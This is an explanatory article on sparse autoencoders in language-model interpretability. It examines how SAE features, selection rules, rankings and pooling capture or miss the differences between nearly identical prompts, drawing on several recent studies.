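# How sparse autoencoder features encode the differences between similar inputs

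## What does a sparse autoencoder record about an input, and how are two inputs compared?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model. It converts a vector of that activity, which people can't read directly, into a much longer vector in which almost every entry is zero. The positive entries often correspond to something recognisable in the text, such as Arabic script or citations in a scientific paper. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

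In the 1990s neuroscientists decomposed natural images into sparse sets of basic signals, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces SAEs back to that work. The current wave began when Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used an SAE to decompose a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) then described training an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4.

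Researchers have since become somewhat less enthusiastic about SAEs. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting a concept named in advance and at steering a model towards one, and that Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave SAE research a lower priority. They argue that SAEs are still good at finding concepts nobody specified beforehand. Comparing two nearly identical prompts is a task of this kind, because the analyst wants to find out what a known change in the text changes inside the model.

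Analysts usually read an SAE's list of active features from the strongest down. This order is useful for learning what a text is about, but much less clearly useful for finding what the model represents differently about two sentences that differ by one word.

### The activation vector and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token, and these vectors make up the residual stream. Barez and colleagues express each vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Attention modules add information from other token positions, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each position separately. The vector at one layer and one token position is called the activation vector, x, and it is the SAE's only input. Information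 about neighbouring tokens therefore reaches the SAE only if attention has already added it to x.

The individual coordinates of x are hard to interpret. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, for example, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than x has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Features stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere slightly with one another, which does little harm when few of them are present at once.

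Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons responding to unrelated inputs don't prove it, and that SAE-like methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues calculate how such neurons can arise without it. In their example, a model has one on/off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive inputs, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the average loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.7.

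### Encoder, decoder and loss

The SAE's encoder computes one score per feature, the pre-activation π, and a selection rule σ sets the weak or negative scores to zero:

π = W_enc x + b_enc

f = σ(π)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = W_dec f + b = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

The direction dᵢ is the i-th column of W_dec. A feature, which many papers call a "latent", is one coordinate of f together with its direction, and the non-negative number fᵢ is its activation strength on that token. The features with a strength above zero form the active set. The formulas don't guarantee that a feature matches a concept a person would name. The dictionary usually has far more features than x has entries. For example, Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features. Recovering that many strengths from 512 numbers is possible only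 because nearly all the strengths are zero.

Their training loss has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, the second term (the L1 penalty) rewards sparsity, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Researchers want to penalise L0, the number of active features, but L0 is flat almost everywhere, so it has no useful gradient for training. With L1, training could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding the directions at unit length. The L1 penalty also reduces the strength of features that are clearly present.

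Neither term of the loss specifically rewards distinguishing two similar inputs. Suppose two activation vectors differ by a short vector of length δ, the loss adds λ for each active feature, and the rest of the reconstruction is perfect. An extra feature that marks the difference reduces the squared error by at most δ² and increases the sparsity penalty by λ. If δ² is smaller than λ, training favours leaving the difference out. The difference may strongly affect the model's next word, but the loss doesn't take into account what the model does with x afterwards.

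### Which features stay active

The oldest selection rule, ReLU, sets negative scores to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its weakness with a feature whose score is high when the feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. ReLU keeps the low positive scores, which are false positives. Lowering the encoder bias removes them but also lowers the true values. The paper proposes JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, sets scores below it to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged. Training penalises L0 directly and approximates the missing gradient in a narrow window around each threshold.

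TopK keeps the k highest scores on each token and zeroes the rest. This let Gao and colleagues set the number of active features directly and drop the L1 penalty, which shrinks activations. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) notes that an SAE with a fixed quota has to drop one feature to admit another. This holds only when all k slots are full. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a ReLU after the selection and reports that, as k grows, the k-th highest score is frequently negative, which leaves its slot empty. Gao and colleagues, however, found the k highest scores almost always positive for reasonable choices of k.

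A fixed quota also gives every token the same number of features, even though some tokens need more than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k highest scores across a batch of n tokens. With this method, some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. During training, a token's active set therefore depends on the other tokens in the batch, which would make prompts harder to compare. Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence at inference by using one fixed threshold, which they estimate by taking the smallest surviving value in each batch and averaging over several batches. At inference, a BatchTopK SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE whose features all share one threshold. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same arrangement but applies a ReLU first.

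A threshold doesn't keep the number of active features constant. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a JumpReLU SAE with a target of 256 active features fell to as few as 122 when its scores were noisy.

All this affects what a difference between two prompts looks like. Take four features, P, Q, R and S. Prompts A and B both give P a score of 6.0, Q 2.2 and R 2.0, while the score of S is 0.3 on A and 2.5 on B. (Real SAEs learn different encoders under different rules, so identical scores are a simplification.)

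| Selection rule | Active on A | Active on B | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | P, Q, R, S | P, Q, R, S | S grows from 0.3 to 2.5 |
| TopK with k = 3 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S | S switches on, R switches off |
| JumpReLU, or BatchTopK at inference, with threshold 1.0 | P, Q, R | P, Q, R, S | S switches on |

Under TopK, R is not among B's active features, even though its score is the same for both inputs. An analyst who has only the lists of active features might well look for a reason why B contains less of R.

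### Subtracting one input from the other

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one controlled respect. Bolik and colleagues, for example, put "shovel" and then "yellow shovel" into the frame "This is a …" and compare the active sets at the noun. Write e for the reconstruction error, the part of x that the decoder fails to rebuild. The two activation vectors are then

x_A = W_dec f_A + b + e_A

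x_B = W_dec f_B + b + e_B

and subtracting one from the other removes the bias:

x_A − x_B = W_dec (f_A − f_B) + (e_A − e_B)

The left side is the difference vector. The identity holds for any SAE, however accurate its reconstruction, because e is defined as whatever the reconstruction misses. It accounts for the whole difference between the two activations but doesn't show which part of that difference the model goes on to use.

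The dictionary accounts for part of the difference between the two prompts' activations. That part is the sum over features of (f_A,i − f_B,i) dᵢ, where f_A,i and f_B,i are the strengths of feature i on prompts A and B, and dᵢ is its direction. A feature with a strength of 9.0 on both prompts contributes nothing, while a feature with a strength of 1.1 on A and 0.4 on B contributes 0.7 times its direction. A distinction can therefore appear as a feature that is active on only one prompt, or as a feature that is active on both at different strengths.

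The difference can also spread across many features. A hundred features that each change by 0.1, along perpendicular directions, produce a difference of length 1. A single feature that changes by 1 produces a difference of the same length but is much easier to notice. The directions in a real dictionary are not all perpendicular, so small changes can add up to more than this or partly cancel. Anything the features don't cover is in e_A − e_B and won't appear in any list of features. Peng and colleagues point out that, in general, a reconstruction holds less information about a token than the original vector does.

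The encoder has its own version of the subtraction, and it explains why so much can go missing:

π_A − π_B = W_enc (x_A − x_B)

Each feature's score shifts by the dot product of its encoder weights with the difference vector, so almost every score in the dictionary generally changes a little. The selection rule removes most of these changes, because a score that stays below the cutoff on both prompts is set to zero on both. A zero in f_A − f_B may therefore mean that the feature's score didn't change, or that it changed but stayed below the cutoff.

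### Four rankings that all go by the name "top features"

An SAE's "top features" are normally the ones with the highest activation strength on the input. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for uncovering hidden behaviours in language models, ranks features this way at each token and keeps the top 50 before filtering them further. The comparison is fair only if the decoder directions have equal lengths. Otherwise, a feature with a small fᵢ and a long dᵢ can contribute more to the reconstruction than one ranked above it.

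Ranking features by their total activation over a corpus gives a different order, which doesn't depend on the prompt. Dense features, which are active on a large share of all tokens, tend to rank highest. Huang and colleagues use a related measure, how often a feature is active, and call a feature common if this frequency is at least 0.5 and rare if it is between 0.005 and 0.05.

Features can also be ranked by how much the model's output changes when each one is set to zero. Gao and colleagues remove single features this way and measure the effect on the logits, the scores from which the model's next-token probabilities are computed. Gradients can estimate this effect with less compute, and the results in *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) suggest that many features that activate strongly on the input have little influence on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right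 Features* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by intervening on features. It separates an input score, which measures how well a feature's activations fit the words its direction promotes, from an output score, which measures whether those words appear when the experimenter amplifies the feature. Features with high input scores steered the model relatively poorly, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

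The difference identity suggests ranking features by |f_A,i − f_B,i|, the size of the change within the pair. Of the four rankings, only this one uses both prompts. The feature at 9.0 on both sides ranks first by activation strength but last here, because its value doesn't change. A single pair is weak evidence, since a feature may differ only because of incidental wording. Separating features, whose values differ reliably between the two sides across a set of minimal pairs, are more useful.

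*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do SAE research, scores these properties separately. It measures how prominently a feature ranks on texts that contain a concept, how well the feature separates those texts from contrasting ones, and how well it steers the model. The separation score is 100 × max(0, 2 AUROC − 1), where AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn text with the concept gets a higher value than a randomly drawn text without it. A feature that is equally strong on both kinds of text has an AUROC of 0.5 and a separation score of zero, however prominently it ranks.

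### Which token, and what pooling discards

Everything so far applies to one token position at a time, so the two prompts need matched positions. In GPT-style models, attention draws only on earlier tokens, so the two prompts have identical activation vectors before the first changed word, and the difference vector there is exactly zero. At the changed word the difference may be large, but much of it can come from the words themselves being different. Later tokens are often more interesting, because where both prompts have the same token at the same position, any remaining difference has arrived through attention. The last token matters because the model predicts the next one from it, and researchers often train probes (simple classifiers that predict a label) on that position alone.

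"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" show why it can be hard to match tokens between inputs. Assume one token per word. Matching by position compares "dog" with "man" at the second token, where neither vector can contain information about the bite because it comes later. "Bit" is the first word where the model could represent who is doing the biting. Matching by word doesn't solve the problem, since "dog" has one word before it in the first sentence and four in the second, so the difference between its two vectors reflects both its role and its position. Adding a full stop helps because both sentences then end in the same token at the same position, with the whole sentence available to it.

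Inserting a word shifts the position of every token after it, so Bolik and colleagues track the noun's position in each input. If the noun spans several tokens, they take the union of the tokens' active sets. In a related experiment on single words, they average the tokens' raw activation vectors.

To get one value per feature for a whole text, researchers have to pool the feature's token values. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the maximum over all token positions. *SAEScientist-Bench* uses the mean of the three largest token values, as a steadier estimate than a single maximum. None of these operations depends on word order. The two dog-and-man sentences contain the same five words in a different order, so if a feature's value at each token depended only on the word there, each method would return the same result for both sentences. In a real model the values also depend on context, so the pooled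 results can differ, but only to the extent that context changes the values.

Pooling also removes information about which features were active on the same token. An SAE might have features for dog, man, grammatical subject and grammatical object. In the first sentence, "dog" and "subject" are active on one token and "man" and "object" on another, and in the second sentence the pairing is reversed. The active set at either noun's position is enough to tell the sentences apart, but the union over all tokens is the same four features for both sentences.

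A maximum misses a change at one token if the feature is stronger somewhere else in both texts. For example, strengths of 8 and 0 in one text and 8 and 3 in the other both pool to 8. A mean keeps that change but shrinks it, and in a text of fifty tokens the difference of 3 becomes 0.06. But averaging is linear, so the difference identity still holds for the mean, with average strengths and average errors in place of the single-token ones. The identity doesn't hold for a maximum or a union, so differences between max-pooled features don't add up to a difference between the model's activations.

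## Do the strongest features separate two nearly identical prompts?

If the strongest features record what distinguishes two inputs, the top feature on a word should change when the word's meaning does. "Space" is the same token in "outer space" and "the space between his teeth", but with different meanings. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 1,112 such sentence pairs in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*.

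### Words with more than one meaning

The pairs come from Word-in-Context, a dataset in which two sentences share a target word and a label records whether the word means the same in both. Minegishi and colleagues kept only the target words that are a single token in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The meanings differ in 556 pairs and match in the other 556. "Space" occurs in both halves, and a matching pair uses it for the gap between someone's teeth and for an open area in a jungle.

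The test puts each sentence and its target word into a fixed template and uses only the feature that activates most strongly on that word. If both sentences have the same strongest feature, the pair is classified as "same meaning", and otherwise as "different meaning". Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same strongest feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different strongest features. Neither number means much alone, because an SAE that activated features at random would have a specificity near 1 and a recall near 0, and one whose strongest feature never changed would have the reverse. Both would classify half the pairs correctly.

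Minegishi and colleagues ran the test on public SAEs for GPT-2 small and two other small open models. The third column here is one minus the specificity they report.

| Model | Same strongest feature when the meaning is the same | Same strongest feature when the meaning differs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 0.66 |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 0.52 |

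For Gemma and Pythia, knowing whether the strongest feature changed barely helps you predict whether the meaning changed. It helps more for GPT-2 small, but even there the strongest feature stayed the same in 62% of the pairs with different meanings.

The two sentences in each pair often share little besides the target word, so they are not minimal pairs, and the strongest feature has more opportunity to change than it would after a one-word edit. This makes the failures more discouraging for anyone who wants to identify a small difference from the strongest features.

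Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small, mostly at layer 4 and with 24,576 features, to compare selection rules. They ranked the rules by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of pairs with the same strongest feature that also have the same meaning. ReLU scored 0.76, JumpReLU up to 0.67 and TopK between 0.62 and 0.66. They conclude that the newer rules, which reconstruct activations more accurately for a given sparsity, don't necessarily separate meanings better.

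F1 is a poor guide here, though. An SAE whose strongest feature never changed would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the F1 of every TopK SAE in the comparison. One JumpReLU SAE came very close to this. Its recall of 0.995 and precision of 0.500 imply that the strongest feature also stayed the same in more than 99% of the different-meaning pairs. TopK with k = 384 had a lower F1, but its recall and precision imply that the strongest feature changed in about 73% of the different-meaning pairs, for an accuracy of about 0.67. The ReLU figures imply an accuracy of about 0.72, but the same paper reports 0.66 for a ReLU SAE of the paper's default size at the same layer, so it's unclear whether ReLU beats TopK for this purpose.

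The SAEs also differed greatly in sparsity. To encode a vector of 768 numbers, the ReLU SAE used 531 active features on average and the JumpReLU SAEs used between 729 and 831. The sparsest TopK SAE used at most 96, so the ranking may not hold for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs with fifty or a hundred active features. Accuracy rose with dictionary size, from 0.60 with eight features per activation dimension to 0.67 with 64, then levelled off.

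Specificity improved from about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers onwards. At layer 4, it was much higher for an SAE trained on the attention output than for SAEs trained on the residual stream or the MLP output. This makes sense, since attention brings in information from the rest of the sentence. But specificity also rises when the strongest feature is unstable, and the attention SAE had a lower F1 than the others because it was worse at giving words with the same meaning the same feature. The deeper layers also had larger reconstruction errors, so some of the apparent improvement could be noise.

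More encouragingly, they found that the full SAE codes for two meanings of a word were further apart, by cosine distance, than the raw activation vectors. This comparison uses every active feature, so the result is consistent with the strongest feature staying the same while weaker ones change. But the published comparison covers only pairs with different meanings, so it doesn't show that the codes are closer together when the meaning is the same.

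In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results on interpretable features with open-source SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Basic feature extraction and steering worked, but the features sometimes activated in unexpected ways, and the researchers had trouble telling thematically similar features apart.

They explain that nothing in an SAE's design limits how similar two features may be. The designer fixes the number of features, and several can cover nearly the same theme, each with a sensible description but no clear boundary between them. A second language model usually writes the descriptions after reading texts on which the feature is active, and Ronge and colleagues worry that this can hide how much a feature's behaviour depends on context. If prompts about brewing coffee and buying coffee both activate a cluster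 of coffee features, it may be hard to say which feature marks the difference, even if the order of the features changes.

### Why strength favours what the prompts share

Two prompts that differ by one word usually share their language, topic, register and most of their grammar. Most of what the SAE has to reconstruct is therefore the same for both, and the strongest features tend to represent this shared part.

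Take four features whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and suppose the codes for prompts A and B are

f_A = (10, 6, 0.8, 0)

f_B = (10, 6, 0, 0.8)

Both prompts have the same top two features at the same strengths. The squared length of A's vector is 100 + 36 + 0.64 = 136.64, and the third feature accounts for 0.64 of it, or 0.47%. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.995. Yet the difference vector, (0, 0, 0.8, −0.8), comes entirely from the two weak features. An analyst who reads only the top two features would conclude that the prompts are identical, and an SAE that left out both weak features would still reconstruct 99.5% of the squared length of either vector.

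The distance between the two activations also limits how much a strong feature can change. With perpendicular directions, no feature's strength can change by more than the length of the difference vector, which is about 1.13 here. The first feature leads the second by 4, so the activation would have to move by at least 4/√2, or about 2.8, for them to swap places. Real dictionaries don't have perpendicular directions, but in a ReLU SAE a feature's strength can change by at most the length of the difference vector times the length of the feature's encoder weights. A very strong feature can therefore switch off only where the two activations are far apart. That may happen at the changed word itself, but much less easily at a later token, where the change has had only a small effect on the activation.

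Training with an L1 penalty makes weak features weaker still. If the directions are perpendicular, the squared error splits into one term per feature, and each strength can be chosen separately. Let a be the true amount of a feature in the activation, f ≥ 0 the strength in the code and L the weight of the penalty. The loss for that feature is

(a − f)² + L f

Its derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + L, which is zero at

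f = a − L/2

Every feature's strength drops by L/2, regardless of its size. If a is smaller than L/2, the formula gives a negative strength, which the SAE doesn't allow. The loss then rises as soon as f moves above zero, so the best value is f = 0 and the feature is left out of the code.

In the example, L = 1 turns the code for A into (9.5, 5.5, 0.3, 0). The strongest feature loses 5% of its strength, while the feature that distinguishes the two prompts loses more than 60%. The distinguishing feature's share of the code's squared length falls from 0.47% to 0.07%. With L = 2, both prompts get the code (9, 5, 0, 0). The difference between them is then entirely in the reconstruction error, so no ranking of the features can recover it.

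This derivation describes the best possible code for each input. A real encoder uses one formula for all inputs and only approximates that code. TopK and JumpReLU don't shrink the surviving features in this way, but they can lose the same distinction, for instance with k = 2 or a threshold of 1.0.

### Features that are active almost everywhere

Some features are active on so much text that they will often be active on both prompts in a pair. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Many researchers had suspected that these were a by-product of training, partly because they are hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them.

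Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace spanned by its dense features. When they removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder, it had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equally large set of ordinary features, dense features appeared as usual. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense features. The model itself therefore seems to hold information that is relevant on a large share of tokens.

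Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. For each feature i, Sun and colleagues look for the other feature j that maximises

cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j)

For two opposite features, both cosines are near −1, so their product is near 1. Most features that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two nearly identical features would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. The opposite pairs probably exist because an activation strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to cover both directions along one line.

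Pairs of features that point in opposite directions along a line can mislead someone comparing two prompts. If prompt A sits at +5 on the line and prompt B at +1, the same feature is active on both, but weaker on B. If A sits at +0.2 and B at −0.2, one feature switches off and its partner switches on, provided the selection cutoff is low enough. That looks like one concept replacing another, although the prompts are ten times closer together than in the first case. Opposite-pointing pairs are therefore one reason a tiny edit can change which features are active, though how often this happens is a separate question.

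Dense features often fail to separate minimal pairs, which may be because the information they carry is real but shared by both prompts. Some track how far a token is from the last full stop, the last paragraph break or the start of the text. Replacing one word with another of the same token length leaves these distances unchanged. Others, in the early layers, are active mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs rather than words like "the" and "in", so swapping one noun for another wouldn't affect them either. Inserting a word, however, can change the position features regardless of the word's meaning.

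In the last layers, many dense features relate to the model's output. Of the dense features at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, about a fifth promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. For another 40% or so, more than a fifth of the norm of the encoder weights lies in ten directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Some of these features help regulate how spread out the model's predictions are. Features like these could well activate differently on two prompts that lead to different answers. That would show that the model's predictions differ, but not which part of the prompt's meaning caused the difference.

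Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. So it would be a mistake to trust every dense feature or to delete them all before comparing two prompts.

### One direction that swamps the rest

In an extreme case, one direction is so large that it distorts how researchers evaluate the whole SAE. Language models often develop massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates of the activation vector at a few token positions. They attract attention to those tokens and can be mostly independent of the input. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured their effect in ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the first principal component (PC1) accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the activations.

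When PC1 holds most of the variance, an SAE can have a good overall reconstruction score but reconstruct everything else poorly. Let w be PC1's share of the variance. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, this factor is about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. A fine distinction between two prompts is much more likely to lie outside PC1, because PC1 barely depends on what the text is about.

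Delisle and Tan also found that PC1 dominates the list of important features. They rank features by removal damage rather than activation strength. Removal damage is the increase in the model's prediction error when they set one feature to zero, averaged over ordinary Wikipedia text. The fifty features with the highest removal damage were often specific to one training run. When they retrained the GPT-2 SAE from a different random start, 47 of the top fifty had no close counterpart, compared with about 27 of fifty features chosen at random.

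The reason is that there are infinitely many ways to build one direction out of several. Delisle and Tan give a construction with two features, whose directions are

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Here v is PC1 and u is any direction perpendicular to it. To represent a signal of size a along v, both features activate with strength a/(2 cos θ), and their components along u cancel. A different training run could use another perpendicular direction in place of u and reconstruct the signal equally well.

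If a = 10 and θ = 80°, each feature needs a strength of about 28.8 to represent a signal of size 10. Removing both features leaves a squared error of 100, but removing only one leaves about 829, because nothing cancels the remaining feature's u part. Each feature therefore looks very important on its own and would rank near the top of a list sorted by strength, even though the two together only rebuild one direction. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, removing only the parts of the top fifty features that lie outside PC1 reproduced between 88% and 100% of the damage, which fits this account.

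This affects an ordinary reading of the strongest features more on some tokens than on others. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens had very large activations, and on those tokens 63 of the 64 active features pointed partly along PC1. On all other tokens, only about three did. The problem was worse in Qwen-2.5-7B, where 27 of 64 did even on tokens without very large activations.

These large values often occur at the first token of a text. Leaving out that token reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen. Two prompts that begin with the same token have identical activations there, so the largest activation in each prompt may contain no information about how they differ. Pooling features by their maximum over all tokens would put the features with these large first-token activations at the top of both prompts' lists.

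Delisle and Tan's remedy is a bypass SAE. They subtract the mean from each activation, remove the part that lies along PC1 and train the SAE on what is left. When they insert the SAE's reconstruction into the model, they add the PC1 part and the mean back so that the model still receives the signal it needs. In the models with the problem, the share of the top fifty features that recurred in another training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction outside PC1 also improved in every model they tested, by 33.9% in Qwen and by less than 5% in the others. An alternative that needs no retraining is to drop every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more from the existing SAE's ranking, which excludes less than 4% of the features in use.

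Adding an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE also works. Two features that partly cancel have a larger total strength than one feature aligned with PC1, so the penalty favours the single feature. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the recurrence of the top fifty features from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no change in reconstruction. However, the same kind of penalty can erase a weak distinction.

Not every public SAE has this problem. The gap between the two reconstruction scores is small in Google's original Gemma Scope SAEs and in OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. Normalising the activations or leaving out extreme ones before training removes most of the gap.

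### Can the most important features switch "is" to "are"?

Delisle and Tan then tested whether the top features encode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They built 32,000 prompts from ten templates, 40 subject nouns and 20 distractor nouns, with every noun in both singular and plural form. Each original prompt has two variants. In the donor, the subject changes number, so the correct verb changes between "is" and "are". In the control, only the distractor changes number, so the verb should stay the same. For example, "the key near the cabinet" could have "the keys near the cabinet" as its donor and "the key near the cabinets" as its control. They kept only prompts with equal token lengths and matching word positions, and used separate templates and words for choosing features and for testing them. The main test sets had only 264 or 512 prompts.

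They started from the fifty most damaging features of an SAE but didn't swap all fifty. They searched the set for the five features that did most to push the model towards the donor's verb, then changed those five from their values on the original prompt to their values on the donor:

x′ = x + Σⱼ (f_donor,j − f_original,j) dⱼ

This adds five terms of the difference between the two activations and leaves everything else unchanged, including the reconstruction error. The edit succeeds if the donor's values make the model switch verbs and the control's do not. Delisle and Tan did this for the ordinary top fifty features, the top fifty after excluding features aligned with PC1, and the top fifty of a bypass SAE.

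| Model | PC1's share of variance | Ordinary top fifty | PC1-aligned features excluded | Bypass SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

In four of the five models, the search through the ordinary top fifty features never found a set of five that flipped the verb, even though it could choose whichever features worked best. These features rank highest on a measure of how much the model depends on them, but either they hardly differ between a singular and a plural subject, or their differences don't affect the choice of verb.

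Excluding features aligned with PC1 helped in three of those four models. The SAE is the same in that condition, so it already had a feature for grammatical number, but the ranking had placed it too low. One feature usually did about as well as several. In Pythia-1.4B, a single feature achieved 31.8%, and adding four more raised this only to 31.9%. Doubling the size of the edit raised success to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% in Qwen, while the top fifty features under the ordinary ranking remained at or very near zero. Apparently, even with the right features, copying their values across was often too small a change to flip the answer.

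In a second version, Delisle and Tan edited the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation and used up to 4,096 test prompts. Success after excluding PC1-aligned features rose to 34% in GPT-2 and 67% in Pythia-1.4B, while the ordinary top fifty features again scored zero in both. But the ordinary top fifty scored 75% in Pythia-70M, 56% in Gemma-2-9B and 32% in Llama 3.1 8B. Every set of features scored zero in Pythia-6.9B, so PC1 can't be the only obstacle.

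These experiments provide no direct evidence about the strongest features on a given prompt. They do show that the top features in a ranking can be influential and still not capture a distinction that a single lower-ranked feature carries.

### When the strongest feature does change

The strongest feature sometimes separates the two inputs. For the two meanings of "space", Minegishi and colleagues multiplied the direction of each sentence's strongest feature by the matrix that converts the model's final activation into scores for each possible next token. This gives the words that the feature promotes most directly. The list included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity" for the sentence about astronauts, and "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated" for the sentence about teeth.

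Minegishi and colleagues' other two examples are less convincing. For "ball" meaning a dance, the strongest feature promoted "oons", "istics" and "park", which seem to complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". They read "park" as a sign of a social gathering, but it seems more likely that the feature represents word endings. For "save", one of the two features promoted "Cache", which they connect with saving data, although the sentence was about keeping family photographs in a drawer. In both cases, the strongest feature changed when the word's meaning changed, but it didn't clearly represent that meaning. They acknowledge that the strongest feature may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning.

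Sun and colleagues found another case among the dense features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, where some opposite-pointing pairs are active over long stretches of text. The active member often switches when the main topic or entity changes. In one text, a pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one member, it tended to write about the matching topic from that text. When a language model judge saw examples from the same text, it could almost always tell which member a completion matched, and called only 2% to 5% of cases unclear. With examples from other texts, it called 53% to 80% unclear. These features can clearly separate two passages, but an analyst's labels for them may not apply to the next pair of prompts.

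In each of these cases the difference is large at the token where the feature is active. The two "space" sentences are about different topics, and so are the passages about the casino and its buyer. Changing the grammatical number of a subject alters the text much less, but number matters constantly in ordinary English. Removing a number feature should therefore raise the prediction error on Wikipedia, which would put the feature high on Delisle and Tan's list before anyone looks at a particular pair, as long as PC1 doesn't displace it. This probably explains why the ordinary top fifty features work in Gemma 2 2B, even though the model's strongest feature was nearly useless for telling word meanings apart.

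Swapping features works less well when the distinction is specific to one prompt. Delisle and Tan repeated the swap on indirect-object identification, where the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The answer depends on who does what in that sentence, not on a property such as plural that recurs throughout a language. Swapping five features from the ordinary top fifty changed the answer in fewer than 3% of cases in every model. Excluding features aligned with PC1 raised this to 12% in GPT-2 but left every other model below 4%.

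## How much does the active set change when the input barely changes?

Weaker features often carry a distinction that the strongest ones miss, so an analyst might look for any feature that is active on one prompt and inactive on the other. Many features differ in this way even between two prompts with the same meaning. To interpret the differences, the analyst needs to know how many features change when only the wording does.

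### Adding an adjective to a noun

Bolik and colleagues took 200 nouns and put up to five compatible adjectives in front of each. They reasoned that a yellow shovel is still a shovel. If the active features were simply a list of the object's properties, "yellow shovel" should keep every feature of "shovel" and add some for "yellow". They tested this with the lost-feature rate:

lost-feature rate = (features active on the bare noun but not on the noun in the longer phrase) / (features active on the bare noun)

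In eight models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 3 27B, the rate was typically between 20% and 60%. With a single adjective, it was lowest in the early layers and levelled off at around 50% in the deep ones. Using five adjectives instead of one raised the rate by roughly 20 percentage points.

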